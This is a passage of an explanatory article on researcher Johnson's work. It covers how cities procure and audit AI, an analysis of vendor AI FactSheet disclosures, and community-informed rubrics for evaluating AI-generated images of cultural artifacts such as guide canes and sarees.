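Even when cities bought AI through a formal process, they did not always check it properly. Vendors knew much more about their products than the cities did, and often left out basic facts unless someone asked. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Asking the right questions only partly solved the problem. A privacy specialist whose department asked for performance figures said it couldn't tell whether they were good enough.

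Cities also lacked leverage over vendors. Vendors refused to say what data they had trained a model on or how accurate it was for different demographic groups, often citing intellectual property. Some would not let cities switch off new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not easily give up software they relied on every day.

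An IT leader given the pseudonym Rebecca turned down a product when the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. She could do this because her city required AI review and she had the authority to refuse the purchase on its behalf. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

The third problem was who should monitor a system after purchase. Vendors often provided no further evaluations. In one city, employees had to invent their own measures to check whether a gunshot detection system still worked. Four interviewees said they evaluated models themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job.

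Johnson and colleagues agreed with the four, arguing that government employees are better placed to represent residents and that vendors have little incentive to report bad results. But many of the employees who would do this work doubted that they had the time or skills, so the team called for training and better evaluation tools, and suggested exploring third-party certification. They also doubted that purchasing power alone would make vendors behave well, and raised direct regulation as an alternative.

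### Advice to governments, and new federal rules

Johnson and her co-authors began turning the interviews into advice before they had finished them. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, invited comments on responsible AI purchasing in its *Request for Information* (2024). Johnson and seven colleagues replied in April on behalf of Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, in *RFI for Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). By then they had interviewed 17 employees in six cities.

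They recommended that federal contracts require vendors to announce new AI features and let agencies turn them off without losing the original product. They also wanted agencies to ask about AI when buying services. One city had hired a company to grade its streets for repair funding, and it discovered that an AI model had produced the grades only after a council member noticed that they favoured some of the wealthiest districts.

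The team suggested short trials before long contracts, and public benchmarks for government uses such as translation. A vendor had assured one city that its translation tool handled Vietnamese, but the tool did badly on the dialect that residents spoke. In the terms of Johnson's earlier work, those residents were a slice, and the general assurance about Vietnamese hid the tool's failure for them. The team also asked OMB to address AI acquired through donations, purchasing cards and other routes outside formal procurement.

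*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a white paper Johnson co-wrote that came out in spring 2025, recommended that local governments adopt an AI policy, review every AI tool whatever its cost, assess risks with a standard template, and consult the people affected. To save effort, a city could approve low-risk tools quickly and examine the others closely. For cities that don't know which AI tools they already use, the white paper describes one city's anonymous survey, which let employees report the tools they used without fear of punishment.

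In their July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Johnson and colleagues argued that no single approach would suit every city. Where departments buy their own technology, a city can either train each department to assess AI or send all requests through a central review. They did not settle who should have the authority to reject a purchase, which had been decisive in Rebecca's city.

OMB published rules for buying AI in October 2024, after the comment. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025, and OMB replaced the rules that April. The new rules favour faster purchasing and American-made AI. They also direct agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

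In December 2025 OMB added rules for large language models to carry out Trump's July order against "woke AI". Agencies' contracts must require models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also obtain a way for users to report bad outputs, along with basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, system or data.

In the 2024 comment, Johnson and her colleagues hoped that vendors would send cities the same notices they had to send federal agencies. Vendors could still do that with these documents, but OMB's rules bind only federal agencies, so a city has no right to the documents unless it negotiates for that right.

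## What did her 2026 papers find about vendor disclosures and AI-generated images?

Cities can use the AI FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition's form of 23 open questions, to ask vendors how their AI works. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public-sector organisations have used it. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, and vendors must fill one in before they can join. But the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, so each government has to judge the answers for itself.

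One of Johnson's two papers at FAccT 2026 looks at what those answers contain. The other is about who should decide whether an AI-generated image is good.

### What vendors wrote on the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Johnson and Blaine Kuehnert, also at Carnegie Mellon, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Ravit Dotan and Heidari. Two members of the team scored the answers with a rubric published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. The rubric gives a 1 for little or no relevant information, a 2 for some, and a 3 for specific and substantial information. The team also interviewed 19 people who complete or use the forms, nine at vendors and ten in public agencies.

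Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 scoring a 3. On training data, only seven scored a 3, while ten scored a 2 and 22 scored a 1. One vendor wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods." Another, which scored a 2, said it trained its chatbot on web pages its government customers had published, but didn't say which governments.

Vendors' answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one forms gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Elsewhere the authors report that 22 forms got the lowest evaluation score. Both figures could be right, since a form might contain a result too vague to earn a 2, but the authors don't explain the difference. No vendor scored a 3 for its performance metrics, and none reported a test on a public dataset.

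One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." To interpret this, a buyer would need to know which questions the vendor used and how it decided that an answer was right. Suppose the test had 100 questions, 80 about opening hours and 20 about who qualifies for benefits. A chatbot that got all of the first group right and half of the second would score 90%, but a city that used it for benefits advice would give wrong answers half the time. The city can't rule this out because it can't see the questions or rerun the test.

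Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time." A buyer would want to know that, but that figure doesn't measure mistakes in the reports.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true or the product was good. They may also overstate how much the industry discloses, because these vendors had chosen to take part in a governance initiative, and companies that didn't might well disclose less.

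### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told the interviewers that they worried about public-records laws, because anything they send to a government may become public. One feared that the information "could get right into your competitor's hands." Another didn't want to describe its methods because they gave it an advantage over other companies.

Some vendors could not have answered fully. They build their products on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4) trained by another company, and they often don't know what data that company used.

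The registry also gives vendors a reason to treat the form as an advertisement, since it may be the first thing a potential customer reads about them. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs." Not every customer wanted technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city cared more about whether the AI solved the problem than how it worked.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should use the FactSheet to start a conversation with a vendor, not to certify quality. If a vendor writes that it manages bias with "a mandatory human review process," a city can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. One public employee recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the question wasn't a trap. The researchers advised the coalition not to base any quality certification on the forms alone.

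The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is strong. The claim that conversation works better has weaker support, because it relies on interviews and the team did not follow purchases to see whether further questions produced better information. In Johnson's earlier study of city procurement, vendors often refused to give such facts even when cities asked directly. A friendly conversation probably helps most when the city can also refuse to buy.

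Mandatory disclosure would remove some of the vendors' reasons for silence. If every company had to answer, answering wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage, and confidential filings would keep the details from competitors. But a vendor can't disclose what it doesn't know, so the rule would also have to cover the companies that train foundation models. And if the questions were as open-ended as the FactSheet's, vendors could still answer vaguely.

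The wording of a rule therefore matters. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems. New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific, calling for bias audits of hiring tools to use measures such as the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether requiring disclosures makes them better or worse, and a study of one voluntary, public form couldn't answer that.

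They do recommend adding independent audits, pilots and governments' own tests. These seem the best remedy for the "90%" problem, because someone other than the vendor would choose the questions. But they cost money and require access to the product, so a small city might have to rely on what other governments have found. The authors suggest that the coalition help its members share their experience.

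The researchers volunteered in the coalition, went to its weekly meetings, and carried out the study with its leaders. This helped them get candid interviews with vendors, who are hard to recruit. It may also have inclined them to look for a better use for the form instead of asking whether the coalition should drop it. Still, the coalition had been discussing a "stamp of approval" for vendors, so the advice on certification was not simply what it wanted to hear.

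### Turning a community's knowledge into a rubric

Any outside test needs someone to decide what counts as a good result. At Microsoft Research, Johnson worked on this problem for models that generate images from text. Her co-authors there included Cecily Morrison and Anja Thieme in Cambridge, Daniela Massiceti in Sydney and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan in New York.

Researchers usually check an automatic measure of image quality by testing whether it agrees with people's ratings of many images. In *Position*, Johnson, Hamna and colleagues (2025) argued that this method breaks down for the "long tail", things that matter to marginalised communities but seldom appear in training data. The ratings have to come from people who know the object, and it is hard to collect enough. Image models may also produce hardly any good images of it. If all the images are what Johnson and colleagues call "shades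 of bad", researchers can't test whether the measure scores good images higher than bad ones.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) had community members help define what a good image is instead of rating images in bulk. Someone else could then apply the definition. The approach comes from social science, where researchers separate defining a concept from measuring it. People can contribute to the definition without knowing how the measurement will work.

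Between December 2024 and April 2025 the team held online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. They discussed six objects, including a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat. Johnson led the UK workshops. Each blind participant brought a friend or relative, usually sighted, and Johnson read out a description of every image. Participants said whether a company could show the image to the public, and why. Then they listed what a good picture of the object must include.

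The researchers sorted these comments into visual features and the reasons behind them, and turned the features that people agreed on into yes-or-no criteria. This is the rubric for a guide cane, a mobility aid that a blind person holds diagonally across the body:

| Reason | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A blind person must be able to use it | Not deformed; no curved handle; a long stick of about five feet; some white sections; a tip at the bottom |
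| Nobody should mistake it for something mainly used by sighted people | Not a wooden walking stick; no decorative stripes like a candy cane |

An image passes only if it meets all seven criteria. One workshop image shows a white cane with a straight body and a rubber tip, but it fails only because the grip is curved.

For comparison, the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write rubrics. Its rubric for the guide cane required a red band near the bottom. The UK participants had disagreed about red tape, and the researchers left it out of their own rubric after learning that it often signals that the user is deafblind. GPT-4o's rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's. A model's draft may be a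 reasonable start for some objects, but someone who knows the object has to check it.

Participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Real notetakers can have a QWERTY or a braille keyboard, but the blind participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, partly because these fit their campaigns for public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues cite this as an example of a choice that only the community can make, yet the finished rubric accepts either keyboard.

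The rubrics agreed with the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images. This is a weak test, as the authors partly acknowledge, because the same participants' comments had shaped the rubrics. Agreement can also be high when a rubric rejects every image. The drum rubric rejected all 16 images and still matched the majority on 88% of them, because participants had accepted only two.

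### Could anyone else apply the rubrics?

The team then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who had led the workshops on an object scored its images by hand. GPT-4o and a second researcher who had not taken part in the workshops scored the same images.

The fifth column of the table is a baseline calculated from the second. It shows the agreement a judge would get by rejecting every image without looking.

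| Object | Images the workshop leader passed | Images GPT-4o passed | GPT-4o's agreement with the leader | Agreement from rejecting everything | Second researcher's agreement with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 94% |
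| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but it did better than simply rejecting every image only for guide canes. Rejecting everything would be useless in practice, and GPT-4o did recognise about two-thirds of the good notetaker images. But the workshop leader had rejected roughly three-quarters of the notetaker images it passed, so a company that used it as a filter would still show users mostly bad pictures of notetakers.

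Its accuracy varied widely between criteria. It agreed with the leader 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was arranged in valid cells. Many of the criteria with low accuracy were very important to community members.

Even the two researchers agreed on only 64% of the guide cane images, less often than GPT-4o agreed with the workshop leader. One researcher took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections, when one was enough. Clearer wording would fix that, but other disagreements were harder to resolve. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments", and the workshop leader remembered that participants were happy with a patterned gold border. The second researcher didn't know this and allowed no embellishment at all, so the two agreed on that criterion only 58% of the time. Their final verdicts on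 the sarees still matched for 94% of images, presumably because most of the disputed ones failed on another criterion.

So the workshop leader had learned things from the community that were still not written down. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding example images and notes on borderline cases, and revising the wording until different people give the same answers. They had not yet tried these changes.

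Where the rubrics work, they show what is wrong with the images as well as how often. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five image models, did best, with 90% of its guide canes and half of its drums passing. Most of its failed drums had decoration that didn't belong. The other four models always left out the black circle in the middle of the drumhead, which gives the drum its tone. The percentages are rough because there were only ten images per model and object. Newer models have since replaced both GPT Image-1 and GPT-4o, but the rubrics could be reused to test them.

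### Who gains from better images?

Johnson had already raised doubts about this kind of work. In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) imagine Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese objects. The company's image model improves, and the company puts it behind a paywall. Thuy's community has to pay for a product that its own knowledge improved, and some members lack a reliable internet connection.

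She might still gain if advertisers used the model to show Vietnamese people more accurately. But Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who found that visibility alone doesn't improve people's material circumstances. A more accurate model could even do harm. A textbook publisher that uses it may stop paying Vietnamese people for advice, and others could use it for impersonation or violent images.

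The story is invented but draws on the authors' experience, so it can show how the benefits might fail to arrive, but not how often this happens. The authors don't oppose asking communities to take part, but they want researchers to be honest with participants about how they are likely to benefit, and to look for ways to give them lasting ownership and control.

The rubric study only partly meets that standard. The researchers said plainly that participants might never see better images. But they consulted participants only once, and paid them £75 in the UK and a 500-rupee voucher, worth less than £5, in India, where the workshops were longer. The researchers decided what went into the rubrics and left out whatever participants disagreed about. They acknowledge that this could favour the dominant view within a community.

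The method is also slow. A company whose model is used worldwide would have to work with thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues accept that workshops like theirs can't cover them all. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a November study from Microsoft Research, Carnegie Mellon and others, makes the same criticism of the rubrics, which need researchers to translate what people say into written criteria. The study skips those criteria. A person chosen by a community organisation rates about 300 images from 1 to 5, and the researchers train a model to predict the ratings.

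They tried this with organisations for blind people in Kenya and for people of short stature in Kenya and the US. On new images, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the community's (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. For the best general-purpose measure overall, it was 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the training, the same model's correlation was about zero. As a filter, the trained version let through 20–50% of the bad images and 69–90% of the good ones. This method reduces the researchers' role, but a developer can't learn from a single score that the handle is the wrong shape, as they could from a rubric.

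The rubric study is close to the subject of Johnson's dissertation, which, according to her website, looks for ways to use people's "lived expertise" when designing measures of how well generative AI performs. She lists AI safety first among her main interests, ahead of evaluation and governance. She hopes to inform policy on "the emerging risks posed by frontier AI models" so that people can better anticipate and address them.
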